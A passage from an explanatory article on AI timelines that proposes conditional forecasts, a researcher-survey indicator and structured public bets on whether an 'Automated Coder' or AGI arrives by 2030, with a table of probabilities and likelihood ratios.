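An unnamed sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is far more alarmed, also wants much more concrete evidence. If Anthropic ever releases the redacted parts, both will be able to find support for their view in them, unless they write down beforehand what they expect to see.

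### Forecasts and bets to write down now

A useful conditional forecast gives one probability if an event happens and another if it doesn't. A generalist might write: "I give AGI by 2035 a 10% chance. If an Automated Coder exists by January 2030, I will give it 35%, and if not, 6%." If the generalist thinks an Automated Coder has a 15% chance of existing by then, the weighted average of 35% and 6% is about 10%, so the forecast is consistent. Anyone could check in 2030 whether the generalist had updated as promised. This would remove much of the asymmetry, because events this decade would then count for or against the late forecast.

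Forecasters could also agree on a measure that rises gradually towards the milestone. In autumn 2026, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount. The headcount answer should rise towards 100% as the milestone approaches, because an Automated Coder is by definition worth more to a company than all of its human software engineers. The question is an imperfect guide because it is hypothetical and asks researchers about their own teams, but OpenAI could repeat it every year with the same wording. The company says laboratories should have to report indicators of this kind.

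Public bets have made less progress. In spring 2025 one sceptic offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. A supporter of short timelines replied that their investments already depended heavily on the outcome, and the two did not agree on terms. Investments are a poor substitute for a bet because AI shares can rise for years without AGI and fall in the year it arrives.

Having the generalist pay first avoids the usual objection to such bets, which is that money may be worthless to an insider who wins because AI has either made everyone rich or killed them. Suppose the generalist in the worked example gives the insider $10,000 in January 2027, and the insider repays a larger sum in January 2030 only if there is no Automated Coder. Ignoring interest, the generalist expects to gain if the repayment is above $11,800 (10,000 ÷ 0.85), and the insider expects to gain if it is below $25,000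 (10,000 ÷ 0.40). If the repayment is set at $18,000, the insider's expected repayment is $7,200. A bank loan at 10% a year would require repaying about $13,300 whatever happened, so by the insider's own forecast the bet is a much cheaper way to borrow.

The contract would need a named judge, because the two sides could easily disagree about whether an Automated Coder existed. It would also need a rule for pauses, such as extending the deadline by a month for every month in which all the leading companies stopped training, and cancelling the bet after a year of pauses.

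The probabilities below are rough judgements of what each side should be willing to state, assuming no long pause. Insiders get 80% for the Automated Coder, instead of Halstead's 60%, because their timelines have shortened since November.

| Result | Deadline | Insiders | Generalists | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's median researcher would give up at least 70% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months | End of 2027 | 55% | 20% | Nearly 3 to 1 for insiders | 1.8 to 1 for generalists |
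| Evaluators confirm that a leading company has an Automated Coder | January 2030 | 80% | 15% | Over 5 to 1 for insiders | Over 4 to 1 for generalists |
| AI meets LEAP's definition of AGI | January 2030 | 60% | 4% | 15 to 1 for insiders | 2.4 to 1 for generalists |

The Automated Coder is the most balanced of these tests, because its arrival before 2030 would count against the generalist forecast about as much as its absence would count against the insider one. The arrival of AGI by then would be very strong evidence against the generalist forecast, but if it didn't arrive, insiders could still make a reasonable case for the early 2030s.
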